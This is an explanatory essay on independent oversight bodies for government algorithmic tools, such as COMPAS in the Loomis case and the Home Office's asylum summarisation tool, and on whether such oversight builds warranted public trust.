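# Oversight Bodies for Government Algorithms and Their Effect on Public Trust

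## Algorithmic tools in government and the bodies that oversee them

An algorithmic tool in government is software that scores, ranks, recommends or decides as part of a public decision. It can be as simple as a points checklist or as complicated as a large language model. An oversight body is an institution outside the agency or court that uses the tool, with a mandate to examine the tool, report on it and sometimes stop it. Scholars, public inquiries and legislators have proposed many such bodies. They want these bodies to catch mistakes, and often hope that independent oversight will make the public more willing to accept the decisions.

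### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that the company Northpointe sells to corrections departments. COMPAS compares a person's record and interview answers with data on other offenders and rates the risk of a new offence from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge nonetheless cited the COMPAS result, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in confinement,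 followed by supervision.

Northpointe treats its method as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors. Loomis argued on appeal that this kept him from testing whether the judge had sentenced him on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The court held that judges may consider a COMPAS score as long as it does not determine the sentence. It also required every report containing a score to carry written cautions about the method's secrecy, doubts about racial bias and the lack of any validation study on Wisconsin offenders. *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), a case note from the Wisconsin State Public Defender, reports that the vote was 7–0 and that the tool's developer says he did not design it for sentencing. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according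 to the encyclopedia entry *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history that appeared in the report, and correct a wrong number of arrests, but he could not check how the software used them to calculate his score. The trial judge had the same bar charts as Loomis and could not check this either. A defence expert testified that the court did not even know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The state's corrections department, which had chosen COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012, could have commissioned a validation study. New York's criminal justice agency had done so, with satisfactory results, but Wisconsin had not yet finished one.

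The justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court had conflicting research on COMPAS. A 2007 report for California's prison system found no sound evidence that the tool predicted reoffending there, while a 2010 study for the same system found it reliable. Journalists at ProPublica, using records on 10,000 defendants in one Florida county, had found that black defendants were more likely than white ones to get a wrongly high rating, which Northpointe disputed. The court wrote that it was "not in a position to evaluate" the science. Justice Shirley Abrahamson added that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and that "few answers were available". Her colleagues had also turned down a brief in which Northpointe offered to explain the tool.

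Nobody with the skill to test the score had both the access and the responsibility to do so. An oversight body would fill that gap. Testing might well have made no difference to Loomis, since the trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, but later defendants in Wisconsin had an interest in the results.

### Where governments use these tools

Courts use risk scores for bail, sentencing and parole. Police forces use software to choose where to patrol and whom to watch. *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, by Purves and Davis, describes both police uses in Los Angeles, where one police captain told a researcher that the patrol software "involves a mathematical equation I know nothing about". Tax offices use algorithms to rank returns for inspection, and welfare agencies use them to flag suspected fraud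 and process claims. Robles (2026), in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, reported that a congresswoman said staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs were getting incorrect information from claims-processing technology.

Counts of such tools are rough. In a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, 35 of the 36 members that took part used AI in at least one area of government (*Adopting and governing AI in government*, 2026). The OECD's earlier *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* reviewed 200 government uses and found long-standing rules-based systems, some machine learning and only a little generative AI. Officials suggested that older tools, such as those in tax offices, may have become so ordinary that agencies no longer think to report them.

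Governments now use language models in decisions with very high stakes. Since April 2026 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has used a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation to condense interview transcripts that can exceed fifty pages for the officials who decide asylum claims. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot in which officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average. Specialists checked every summary before an official saw it, and they withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete.

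The Home Office did not continue that full check after the rollout. Drawing on ministers' answers and freedom-of-information replies, the campaign organisation Open Rights Group reported in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that Home Office experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July 2026. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 203 were checked and 45 failed. This 22% failure rate is more than double the pilot's, though the Home Office has not published its marking form and the two rates may not measure quite the same faults. The Home Office does not tell claimants that software has summarised their interview.

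### What counts as an oversight body

The Home Office defends its use of the tool by saying that a person decides every claim. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Alex Norris (2026) said that officials must read all the evidence and cannot use the tool to decide a case. This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop, meaning that an official reviews or takes each decision the tool informs.

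An official with the transcript open can notice that a summary has left out an arrest, which is a real safeguard. But she sees only her own cases, so she could not tell if summaries left out arrests in one case in ten, or more often for claimants from one country. Finding such patterns is a job for an oversight body. Some of the 23 minutes saved presumably come from reading the transcript less closely, although none of the eleven officials whom the Home Office interviewed about this tool thought that a summary had influenced a decision.

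An agency's internal ethics board can look across cases, but it answers to the people who chose the tool. Purves and Davis make the same point about police misconduct. They argue that a strong internal affairs division makes a department more trustworthy, and that a city can go further by making the division a separate agency, which removes the conflict of interest.

Legislatures are outside the agency and write the laws that create oversight bodies, but they don't regularly examine software. Two British MPs, Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer, sent ministers eleven written questions and two letters about the asylum tools between March and August 2026. According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office sometimes contradicted itself in its replies and refused to release the prompts that steer the software. A court reviewing a single case can compel answers, but it decides whether someone broke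 the law in that case, using the evidence the parties bring, and in Loomis they brought little.

Britain has an outside inspector for borders and immigration, who by late October 2026 was considering an inspection of the Home Office's asylum tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Many countries have only weaker bodies. The OECD found that 30 of 36 countries had at least one public institution responsible for governing AI in the public sector, but those institutions mostly issue guidance and do little enforcement. Some, like the Czech government's AI committee, are also responsible for promoting the use of AI, so the figure of 30 is not a count of oversight bodies.

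### From keeping a list to ordering a halt

An oversight body's legal powers largely determine what it can achieve. Roughly from weakest to strongest, these may include keeping a register, advising, hearing complaints, demanding documents, auditing, approving tools before use, and ordering agencies to stop using them.

Suppose a benefits agency pays 200,000 households and buys software that gives each one a fraud score. Every year the agency freezes payments to the 2,000 households with the highest scores while investigators look into them, and the investigators find fraud in 300. The software adds points whenever a household's income changes from month to month, so 1,200 of the 2,000 are households that live on temporary work. The investigators find fraud in 100 of those 1,200 and in 200 of the other 800. The agency knows the total of 300 but has never broken it down.

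An algorithm register is a public list of the tools an authority uses, with their purpose and safeguards. A body that only kept the register would learn that the score exists, who sells it and what protections the agency says are in place, but nothing about temporary workers. It could publish this information and complain if it heard that a tool was missing. Registers also rely on agencies to fill them in, and according to Open Rights Group, the Home Office has put neither of its asylum tools on the British register.

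A body with only a right to advise would see what the agency chose to show it, probably a slide reporting a 15% success rate. A sharp adviser might ask about changing incomes and recommend dropping them from the score, but the agency could ignore her recommendation.

Complaints would let the body hear from people the agency did not pick. If forty households complained and thirty of them lived on temporary work, the body would have its first real clue and could ask the agency to reopen those cases. But people can only complain about what they know. A household told of a "routine review" in a letter has no reason to suspect that it was scored, and British asylum claimants are in much the same position.

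With the power to demand documents, the body would get the contract, the factors and their weights, and the seller's own tests. Nobody outside Northpointe had this kind of information in Loomis. The body would learn that a changing income adds points, and it might discover that the seller had tested the software only on households in another country. It could raise those facts with the agency and publish them if the law let it override the seller's claim to secrecy. It would still not know how much harm the income factor does in practice.

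To find this out, the body needs an audit, a structured examination of a tool's data, code, outputs or use against stated criteria. Auditors would split the 2,000 cases by type of work and expose the fault. They would find fraud in 25% of the flagged households with steady work but only about 8% of those with temporary work, and 1,100 innocent households in the temporary-work group with no money coming in. Good auditors would also have investigators visit a random sample of households with low scores, because otherwise nobody knows how much fraud the software misses. If they found fraud in 5% of those households, the score would be doing better than chance overall, and the remaining question would be whether that justifies freezing payments before anyone has investigated. The body could show its figures and recommend changes, but it could not impose those changes.

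Auditing a language model is harder because auditors can't tell from a list of weights why it dropped a sentence, so they have to test its outputs in bulk. The digital rights group EFF argues in *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) that government systems used for consequential decisions must be interpretable, explainable and auditable, and that many of the most popular AI designs are not.

A body that had to approve tools before use could ask for this analysis before any household lost a payment. It could then refuse approval or set a condition, such as continuing payments during investigations. But it would have to work from old case files, which mostly cover households that investigators already suspected. Its approval would also be weak evidence of how the score would perform after the population changed.

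The power to order a halt gives the body no new information. Before an audit, it would lack the information to weigh the harm to 1,700 innocent households with frozen payments against the 300 frauds that the agency might otherwise miss. After an audit, it could stop the freezes until the agency had repaired the score.

Most governments lack even the milder arrangements. Of the 36 countries in the OECD survey, 6 had an open algorithm register, 8 had a channel for citizens' feedback or complaints, 11 carried out audits after deployment and 14 required a risk assessment beforehand. These figures include safeguards that agencies apply to themselves, and they leave out the United States and Germany, which did not take part.

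### Trust and legitimacy

Even if an oversight body has all these powers and uses them well, people may not trust the agency more as a result. Whether they do depends on what one means by trust.

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on an institution whose conduct they cannot check themselves. A claimant trusts an agency, for example, when she promptly reports a rise in income and expects it to adjust her payment, not accuse her of something. Trustworthiness is whatever about the agency makes her trust warranted. Purves and Davis adapt the philosopher Karen Jones's account of trust between people to institutions. They hold that a fully trustworthy institution is competent, has rules and incentives that by design lead its staff to do what the public counts on them to do, and gives the public adequate reason to believe all this. A secret scoring method makes the last condition hard to meet,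 which is one reason they recommend regular outside audits.

Legitimacy concerns the right to decide. Perceived legitimacy, which the literature usually calls descriptive legitimacy, is the public's belief that an authority has that right. Normative legitimacy is whether the authority actually has it, whatever people believe. If a corrupt government hides its corruption well, nearly everyone can believe it has the right to rule even though it does not.

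Much of the practical interest in perceived legitimacy goes back to the American psychologist Tom Tyler. With Yuen Huo, he found that people who generally viewed legal authorities as legitimate were more likely to say they followed the law in everyday life and went to those authorities for help. Building on this, Purves and Davis describe a downward spiral in which a police department that the public no longer sees as legitimate gets fewer witnesses and crime reports, solves fewer cases, and so deserves even less confidence than before.

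The finding is a correlation between what people believe and what they report doing, so it doesn't show whether one causes the other. Easy dealings with the police, for example, may lead someone both to think well of them and to stay out of trouble. The finding is also limited to legal authorities. It seems plausible that claimants treat a welfare agency the same way, but the finding doesn't show this. Tyler and Huo also treat legitimacy as closely tied to trust, so a study with one of these words in its title may have measured the other.

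Claimants can trust an agency while its tool is unsound and lose trust after the tool is repaired, as the fraud score illustrates. While the score was faulty, the agency froze payments to 1,700 innocent households a year. These were under 1% of the 200,000, and most of the others had never heard of the software, so a survey at that point could easily have found that claimants trusted the agency. Now suppose that auditors publish their figures and the agency repairs the score and stops freezing payments in advance. The tool is then sounder than ever, but trust in it may well be at its lowest, because every claimant has just read about the 1,100 temporary-work households. Purves and Davis accept that a whole institution can likewise deserve trust, fail to get it, and lose legitimacy as a result.

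## The case that independent oversight earns public trust

Defenders of oversight bodies argue that an agency with a secret or complicated tool cannot show by itself that the tool works, but an outside body can. This gives the people who depend on the agency a new reason to trust it. Purves and Davis make this argument in the most detail, for police forces and courts. Defenders rarely promise that the public will think better of an agency soon after an audit.

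### What an institution needs to deserve trust

Purves and Davis begin by noting that people have to depend on the police and the courts whether they trust them or not, because the state has a monopoly on the domestic use of force. On Karen Jones's account, a person deserves trust if she is competent and treats others' reliance on her as a compelling reason to do what they expect. A teacher who marks essays fairly only because he fears getting caught is competent but lacks this motive.

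That test is hard to apply to institutions, which may not have motives. The book *Cooperation Without Trust?*, by Karen Cook and two co-authors, argues that trust in an institution has no reasonable basis, partly because outsiders know so little about the motives of the people inside. Purves and Davis answer that an institution's design can take the place of motive. They call an institution responsive if its rules and incentives produce the right conduct by design rather than by luck.

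Purves and Davis use the example of the Rampart scandal in Los Angeles, which implicated as many as 70 police officers in crimes that included stealing cocaine from evidence lockers. The department's own inquiry found that supervision had been inadequate. Purves and Davis argue that the weak supervision would have made the department less trustworthy even if every officer had behaved well. Their argument implies that an outside check can make an agency more trustworthy without changing anybody who works there.

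A department could be competent and well designed without residents having any way to know it, so Purves and Davis make evidence a third condition. A teacher meets this condition by writing comments that show students their essay marks were not arbitrary. A defendant given a risk score of eight out of ten gets no such explanation.

### Four kinds of opacity

Purves and Davis think that algorithmic tools threaten all three conditions but most obviously damage the third, through four kinds of opacity. Proprietary opacity arises when a company keeps its code secret. One New York prisoner was denied parole after a program scored him on wrong data, and he could not get access to the program to prove that the error had mattered. Technical opacity remains when the code is open but few people can read it. Fundamental opacity affects machine-learning systems, whose rules come from a long statistical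 optimisation that even experts struggle to explain in human terms. Implementation opacity comes from how the agency uses the software. People don't know what part a score plays in a decision, and many defendants are surprised to learn that it plays a part at all.

A legislature could end proprietary and implementation opacity by ordering disclosure. Disclosure does much less to reduce technical and fundamental opacity, because source code is of little use to a claimant unless someone with training examines it for her.

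Opacity harms trust because of what it could hide. Officials who wanted to discriminate could train a tool on records skewed by past prejudice, then defend it as neutral because it does not use race. A police department that does not do this has no way to prove it. Purves and Davis conclude that the possibility alone makes the department less trustworthy, especially for Black Americans, who already have reasons for suspicion. This is a strong conclusion, since it means an honest department is less trustworthy because of what a dishonest one could do under the same secrecy. Someone who thinks trustworthiness depends only on conduct would say that the honest department deserves trust but has failed to show it. On both views, the remedy is for the department to show that it does not discriminate in this way.

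Purves and Davis argue that a watchdog can miss some kinds of unfairness if it only compares a tool's results across racial groups. They borrow an example from the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, in which a tool counts leaving school early as a sign of future crime. If black defendants left early because their schools were worse, relying on the tool means using one injustice to justify another, and nobody can see this from the scores alone.

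The reply is right, but it doesn't show that auditors always need the code. They could settle Hellman's worry with a list of the factors and some knowledge of local schools. In the invented case of the fraud score, auditors found the fault by sorting old case files. But a private watchdog group usually has neither the list nor the files. An oversight body mainly adds legal access to such records and staff who know how to use them.

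Purves and Davis therefore want legislators to allow the use of such tools only if unaffiliated experts regularly audit both the code and its recommendations. To get around trade secrecy, a law could open every system to auditors while leaving the company's other rights intact, or it could forbid courts and police forces to buy systems that nobody may audit. They don't favor either option, but note that the purchasing rule would give companies a commercial reason to cooperate.

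Another suggestion is that police forces use predictive tools on their own officers. In 2015 and 2016, researchers worked with the Charlotte-Mecklenburg police in North Carolina on a model that predicts which officers are at risk of a harmful encounter with a member of the public. It correctly flagged about 12% more such officers than the department's existing warning system, and the developers were open about how it weighed each factor.

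Purves and Davis concede that neither remedy is "a panacea" and call their recommendations, at best, steps in the right direction. Algorithms in criminal justice raise problems well beyond opacity, and they don't claim that audits solve those problems. Their argument for audits also has a gap. An audit gives the auditor a reason to believe that the tool works, but a resident who cannot read code probably can't assess the audit either, so she needs some reason to believe the auditor.

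### Relying on whoever vouches for the tool

In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) start from the point that most people are subject to AI, often without knowing it, rather than users who weigh up a product and decide whether to adopt it. In standard accounts of trust, a person judges whether something is able and well-intentioned, decides to accept the risk, and then acts. Members of the public can do none of this for the systems that affect them, because they lack the expertise to judge the systems and the information to estimate the risk, and they usually have no way to refuse.

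In other areas, people trust a system of rules and enforcement instead of each thing it covers. Passengers, for example, board a plane without inspecting it. Knowles and Richards argue that people likewise need "the sanction of authority" for AI rather than trust in individual systems. By this they mean the word of expert auditors with the resources to examine a system and the power to act on what they find.

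Knowles and Richards explain why people might trust auditors by drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who held that institutions rest on shared signs, norms and power. A white coat, for example, is a sign by which patients recognize a doctor. Norms keep their force as long as people see that those who break them face consequences. Power must also be visible, and people trust it more when something checks it. For AI, this would require an agreed standard of evidence for words like "fair", a growing body of published rulings on particular systems, somewhat like case law, and regulators who can enforce those rulings. An internal ethics board could not give the public this kind of assurance.

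Knowles and Richards conclude that explaining to the public how a system works has no direct role in earning public trust, and may even reduce it. Giving people an explanation implies that they should check the system themselves, when auditors are there so that they don't have to. Explanations should therefore go to the auditors. They also conclude that regulators must weed out harmful systems and that officials must say publicly that this has been done.

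All of this is theory, and the claim that explanations backfire is a conjecture. It is most plausible for the large majority who only want to know that somebody competent is in charge, and it applies poorly to someone like Eric Loomis, who wanted to contest one score in one case. Knowles and Richards welcome lawsuits, which they expect to develop the norms, but a person who doesn't know how a tool treated her will have trouble bringing one.

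### Why an official in the loop is not enough

An easier option for governments is to promise a human in the loop. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, guidance papers and other policy documents that rely on this promise in some form. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine. Others stress that officials keep their discretion. The most demanding require "meaningful" human input, but none defines that term.

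Green finds little evidence that officials can do what these policies expect. London police officers monitoring a live facial recognition system believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges regularly override risk scores, but often to detain people the tool recommended releasing, and they are often harsher on black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations of the algorithm don't reliably help, and in some experiments they made people trust wrong advice more.

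Later findings are mostly similar. In an experiment by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany followed an AI system's advice equally often whether or not it had been programmed for fairness. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) warned that adding a person is unlikely on its own to prevent wrongful outcomes.

Green himself, however, cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff caught many of the algorithm's errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judges, describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm, apparently because they picked out relevant information that it lacked. The same paper warns that much of the research in this area is of low quality. It therefore seems safer to say that some people can oversee algorithms and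 many can't than to say that nobody can. An agency won't know whether its own staff can do it until it tests them.

Language models make the reviewer's job harder. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that review can work for a narrow tool because the official only has to decide whether its output makes sense in a wider context that she knows. A general-purpose model does the analysis itself, so she can find a mistake only if she already knows the right answer or works it out. A Home Office official checking a summary of an asylum interview for omissions must read the whole interview, so the summary saves her very little time. The paper calls the combination of large time savings and real human review incoherent. That claim is too strong for outputs that are easier to check than to produce, such as a quotation with a page number, but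 it looks right for omissions.

More seriously for public trust, Green argues that the promise of human review gives legislators and the public a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt tools that nobody would accept without a human in the loop. That promise also shifts blame away from those who chose the tools. After Detroit police arrested a black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and disciplined the officers, although he and the companies, not the detective, had chosen to put the system into service. He had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

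Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a tool in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions. The agency must first establish whether the use crosses a red line, as he thinks police facial recognition does. Greater accuracy can't justify a use that crosses one. If the use doesn't, the agency must ask how much discretion the decision needs and how reliable the tool is. It may rely mostly on software if the decision needs little discretion and the tool has passed rigorous, open tests. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is poor. In mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency may add the tool only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

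That research has to include the officials. Green wants experiments with lay people first, because they are quick and cheap, then experiments with practitioners, and then monitoring once the tool is in use. Before freezing anyone's payments, the benefits agency would have had to show that investigators who had the fraud score made better decisions than those who didn't.

The agency must then publish its justification and win approval from the public or an elected body. For local government, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments must report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the city council discusses the report in public before voting. For state and federal agencies, he would extend the American notice-and-comment procedure. Under that procedure, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains how the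 final rule responds to them, and courts often check whether it has done so.

### Auditors, a regulator or a vote

A city council can refuse a tool but cannot easily keep examining dozens of them as they change. This is one reason Bunnell, in *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms* (2021), prefers a permanent regulator, an independent "Algorithmic Transparency Commission" in each state or city. He argues that legislatures lack the time and expertise for regular audits, and that splitting authority among several agencies tends to produce inaction. The US Constitution also prevents the federal government from dictating which algorithms a state uses to run its own laws.

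Bunnell's examples show how large the errors can be. Colorado's benefits system contained more than 900 mistakes and produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions about health coverage, food stamps and welfare. In Michigan, an algorithm improperly disqualified more than 19,000 people from food assistance without sufficient notice or a chance to be heard.

His commission would write minimum rules on disclosure and fairness, carry out audits, hold hearings and issue subpoenas. People could also enforce the rules by suing agencies that broke them. The commission is modeled on the ethics commissions that most American states already have. New York's, which at the time covered more than 250,000 state officers and employees, described its purpose as restoring public trust in government.

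Public disclosure would depend on a tool's risk. For the most dangerous tools, Bunnell's commission could require publication of the source code and training data. For others, it might publish only the tool's purpose, the factors it considers and its likely errors, while the commission and perhaps an outside auditor inspected the code in private. He worries that if companies had to disclose more, they would refuse to sell to governments or charge them much more. He admits that the structure remains "by design, unaccountable to the public".

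Green could hardly accept that phrase, since he wants the public or its representatives to have the final say. Knowles and Richards would object less if people could see the regulator at work. Purves and Davis ask citizens to rely on independent experts, Bunnell asks them to rely on a standing agency, and Green asks them to rely on their elected representatives or their neighbours at a public meeting.

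The choice between auditors and a council depends partly on what might be wrong with the tool. Only an expert with access could discover that a fraud score is correct for 8% of the temporary workers it flags and 25% of the people with steady jobs. But expertise doesn't settle whether a government may stop a family's income when its suspicion has a one-in-four chance of being right. That is a question of values, and a council has a standing to decide it that an auditor lacks. The proposals can therefore be combined, with auditors establishing the error rates and a council deciding whether to accept them. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. Any such combination would need this record, because without it auditors and councillors could each assume that the other had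 dealt with a problem.

### What a clean report is worth

How much should a favourable report change a citizen's mind? The following example is purely illustrative and uses invented numbers. A citizen thinks that a government tool is sound with probability 0.6. An oversight body examines it. If the tool is faulty, the body discovers this with probability d, and it never raises a false alarm about a sound tool. The body gives the tool a clean report. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the tool is sound is now

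0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − d)).

The top of the fraction is the chance that the tool is sound, since a sound tool always gets a clean report. The bottom adds the chance that the tool is faulty and the body misses the fault. Out of 1,000 tools, for example, 600 would be sound and 400 faulty.

| Chance of catching a faulty tool (d) | Clean reports | Adverse reports | Belief after a clean report | Average belief over all 1,000 tools |
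|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 680 | 320 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 840 | 160 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A clean report raises belief in a tool substantially if the oversight body is good at finding faults, and not at all if it never finds any. This supports giving such bodies strong powers. But average belief, shown in the last column, stays the same as detection improves, because the greater confidence in tools with clean reports is exactly offset by the larger number of tools exposed as faulty. With the detection rate d at 0.8, belief rises to 0.88 for 680 tools and falls to zero for the 320 that the body has exposed, leaving the average at 0.6.

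Reporting alone therefore cannot raise warranted trust on average. It can still shift trust toward the tools that merit it, so that people can rely on the 680 tools with more confidence and challenge the other 320. This assumes that the citizen's initial belief about the tools was accurate. If 900 of the 1,000 tools were actually sound, the same body's reports would raise her average belief from 0.6 to about 0.81. Where people have been too optimistic, honest reports will lower the average. Knowles and Richards think that the public starts out with too little trust in AI because of science fiction and scandals, though they also think that much of the distrust is justified.

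If public trust is already accurate, oversight can raise it only by changing the tools. If the body orders the 320 exposed tools out of service, 600 of the remaining 680 are sound, and a citizen who knows this can be 88% confident that any given tool still in use is sound. If the agencies repair all 320 instead, 920 of the 1,000 are sound. Deterrence could work even without such orders. Suppose agencies expect to be caught, test more carefully, and launch only 200 faulty tools alongside the 600 sound ones. Three-quarters of the tools are then sound before the body publishes anything.

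This favours proposals that give overseers power over the tools, such as Green's approval before use and Bunnell's enforceable rules. The audits that Purves and Davis recommend would help to the extent that agencies must act on them. A register alone helps least. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's AI register, argues that registers that don't lead to further scrutiny may steady trust superficially but risk eroding it over time. The study did not measure trust, but the arithmetic gives some reason to expect the same effect.

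The citizen also has to know roughly how many faults the body catches. If it catches none but is reputed to catch 80%, she will be 88% confident that each tool it clears is sound, when only 60% of them are. Green's complaint about officials in the loop fits this pattern, since the public credits them with catching errors that they mostly miss. She can also trust the body too little. If it catches 80% of faults and she thinks it catches 40%, she will be only 71% confident in tools that are sound 88% of the time. This is a good reason to publicize a regulator's removal of a harmful system, as Knowles and Richards want. An agency that quietly withdraws a faulty tool makes its remaining tools more reliable on average, but gives the public no reason to believe so.

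## The case that oversight does not produce trust, or should not aim to

Some critics of oversight doubt that closer checking increases public trust and think it may reduce it. Others say that governments should not be trying to raise trust, or worry that a watchdog's approval will protect tools that no agency should use. Few critics object to catching faulty software.

### Checking can breed suspicion

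The philosopher Onora O'Neill thought that Britain's efforts to make its public services more accountable were reducing confidence in public institutions, though many people had hoped they would restore it. She discussed these efforts in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), a set of excerpts from her Reith Lectures for the BBC. Over the previous two decades, schools, hospitals, universities and police forces had acquired targets, league tables, inspections and new complaint procedures. The accounting scholar Michael Power, in *The Audit Society*, traced the same growth in checking to political demands for accountability.

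Inspectors can't easily measure good teaching or good policing, so they count exam passes and solved crimes, which gives staff a reason to focus on those numbers. A school can raise its results by switching to an exam board with easier papers. A hospital can concentrate on the procedures that shorten its waiting list fastest, even if other patients need treatment more. Record-keeping also takes time from the work, and O'Neill said the procedures for preparing cases were so demanding that police brought fewer criminals to court. The public then blames teachers and doctors for chasing targets that the government set. People also receive more comparisons and more ways to complain, which O'Neill thought "builds a culture of suspicion" and might eventually make professionals cynical enough to justify that suspicion.

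Power worries more about the checkers. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, he argues that the public expects more assurance from auditors than they can give. Auditors can more easily confirm that an organisation has the right procedures and paperwork than find out whether it does its job well. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, answers later critics with a model of the audit trail, in which the records that make work checkable also shape the work. The anthropologists Shore and Wright (2015), in *Audit Culture Revisited*, likewise argue that audit procedures undermine professional autonomy and have unintended consequences.

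Something similar could happen at the invented benefits agency, whose fraud score is correct for 15% of the 2,000 households it flags. If an oversight body demanded 20%, the agency could improve its software, or it could tell investigators to count late paperwork as fraud, which would meet the target with 100 such cases. The body would then record an improvement because 100 more families had been found to have committed fraud.

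A watchdog could also cause suspicion just by existing. A claimant who first learns of the fraud score by reading that the government has appointed an inspector to examine it may reasonably conclude that somebody had reason to worry. O'Neill doesn't make this argument, and it is a guess about psychology that only an experiment could settle.

O'Neill's evidence that audit damaged trust rests mostly on timing. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she pointed out that governments had been strengthening accountability for twenty or thirty years while polls generally showed falling trust. She said that anyone who saw this pattern elsewhere would assume the remedy was wrong. But scandals or a more hostile press could have lowered trust over the same years, and nobody knows what the polls would have shown without the audits.

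O'Neill also had little faith in the polls. She noted in 2002 that people tell pollsters they don't trust the police, then call the police when they are in trouble. She used the polls because the reformers had promised that accountability would revive public trust, and she wanted to judge them by their own standard. This is a fair criticism of the promise, but much weaker evidence that audits caused a decline in trust, since she doubted whether trust had declined.

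O'Neill's doubts apply especially to government software. She argued that when people have a choice, their actions show whom they trust. Those who really distrust tap water can boil it or buy bottled water. When people have no choice, their actions show very little, so the only other evidence is what they say. A benefits claimant can't take her claim to a rival agency with a different fraud score, so applying is no sign of trust, and her answer to a pollster may not be a reliable sign either.

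### O'Neill's intelligent accountability

O'Neill wanted to keep checks on public servants through what she called intelligent accountability, which would leave institutions some room to govern themselves and would not try to reduce everything to standard indicators. Institutions would account for their successes and failures to independent people, who would have enough time and experience to assess the evidence and would report their findings.

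This describes fairly well an oversight body whose auditors can open case files and question officials, but it poorly describes one that collects completed checklists. O'Neill's argument therefore counts against some ways of overseeing algorithmic tools and in favour of others. It may count most heavily against the tools themselves, since a risk score replaces an official's judgement of a person with a single number, much as a league table does for a school. She was not writing about software, but her argument seems to apply to a caseworker who has to justify every departure from a score.

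In her 2009 lecture, O'Neill proposed two tests for any system of accountability. It should lead institutions to behave in a more trustworthy way and help outsiders decide whether to trust them. A system can easily pass one test and fail the other. Her example is the medical consent form. A doctor may be trustworthy, but the rules require her to hand over pages of text that most patients can't follow, and the signature mainly protects her from liability. O'Neill thinks patients might trust her more if she explained the procedure simply and honestly.

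A strict audit of the fraud score could fail in the same way. If auditors sent the agency a technical annex and the agency repaired the software, the tool would improve but claimants would have no new information. Knowles and Richards, who want explanations to go to auditors, would accept much of this. O'Neill rejects giving professionals the audit and everyone else public relations. Her position seems stronger when people have a decision to make. A household with frozen payments has to decide whether to appeal, and it would help to know that 85% of households in its position turn out to be innocent, but not to be told that an independent regulator monitors the system.

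O'Neill says there is no complete answer to the question of who guards the guardians, or in this case, why anyone should believe the auditors. Every safeguard depends on somebody whom the public must eventually trust without proof. She concludes only that people can trace a particular claim to a particular source and run some checks on it, and that an institution can make this easier or harder.

### Aiming for well-placed trust

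Even if oversight did raise trust, more trust might be the wrong goal. In *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance*, Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik (2024) base this view partly on the limits of neural networks. Engineers can measure how often a neural network gets the right answer, but unlike the designers of many older programs, they have no mathematical guarantee that its answers are correct. A benefits agency that uses such a network can therefore never offer claimants a tool that merits complete trust. The paper warns that a government preoccupied with winning public trust may neglect the harder question of what would make its systems deserve it. It recommends "watchful trust", a willingness to rely on an institution combined with vigilance and some distrust.

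Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems*, distinguishes four situations, depending on whether a system deserves trust and whether people trust it. People are right to trust a sound tool and to distrust a faulty one. If they distrust a sound tool, they lose its benefits, and if they trust a faulty one, its errors go unchecked.

A simple poll doesn't show whether trust is deserved. Suppose that 40 of 100 claimants trust a faulty scoring tool, and a publicity campaign raises the number to 70. The poll would show a gain of 30 points in trust, but 30 more claimants would be wrong about the tool. O'Neill made the same point when she told an audience interested in auditing in the aftermath of the financial crisis that audits which encourage trust in the untrustworthy are not worth having.

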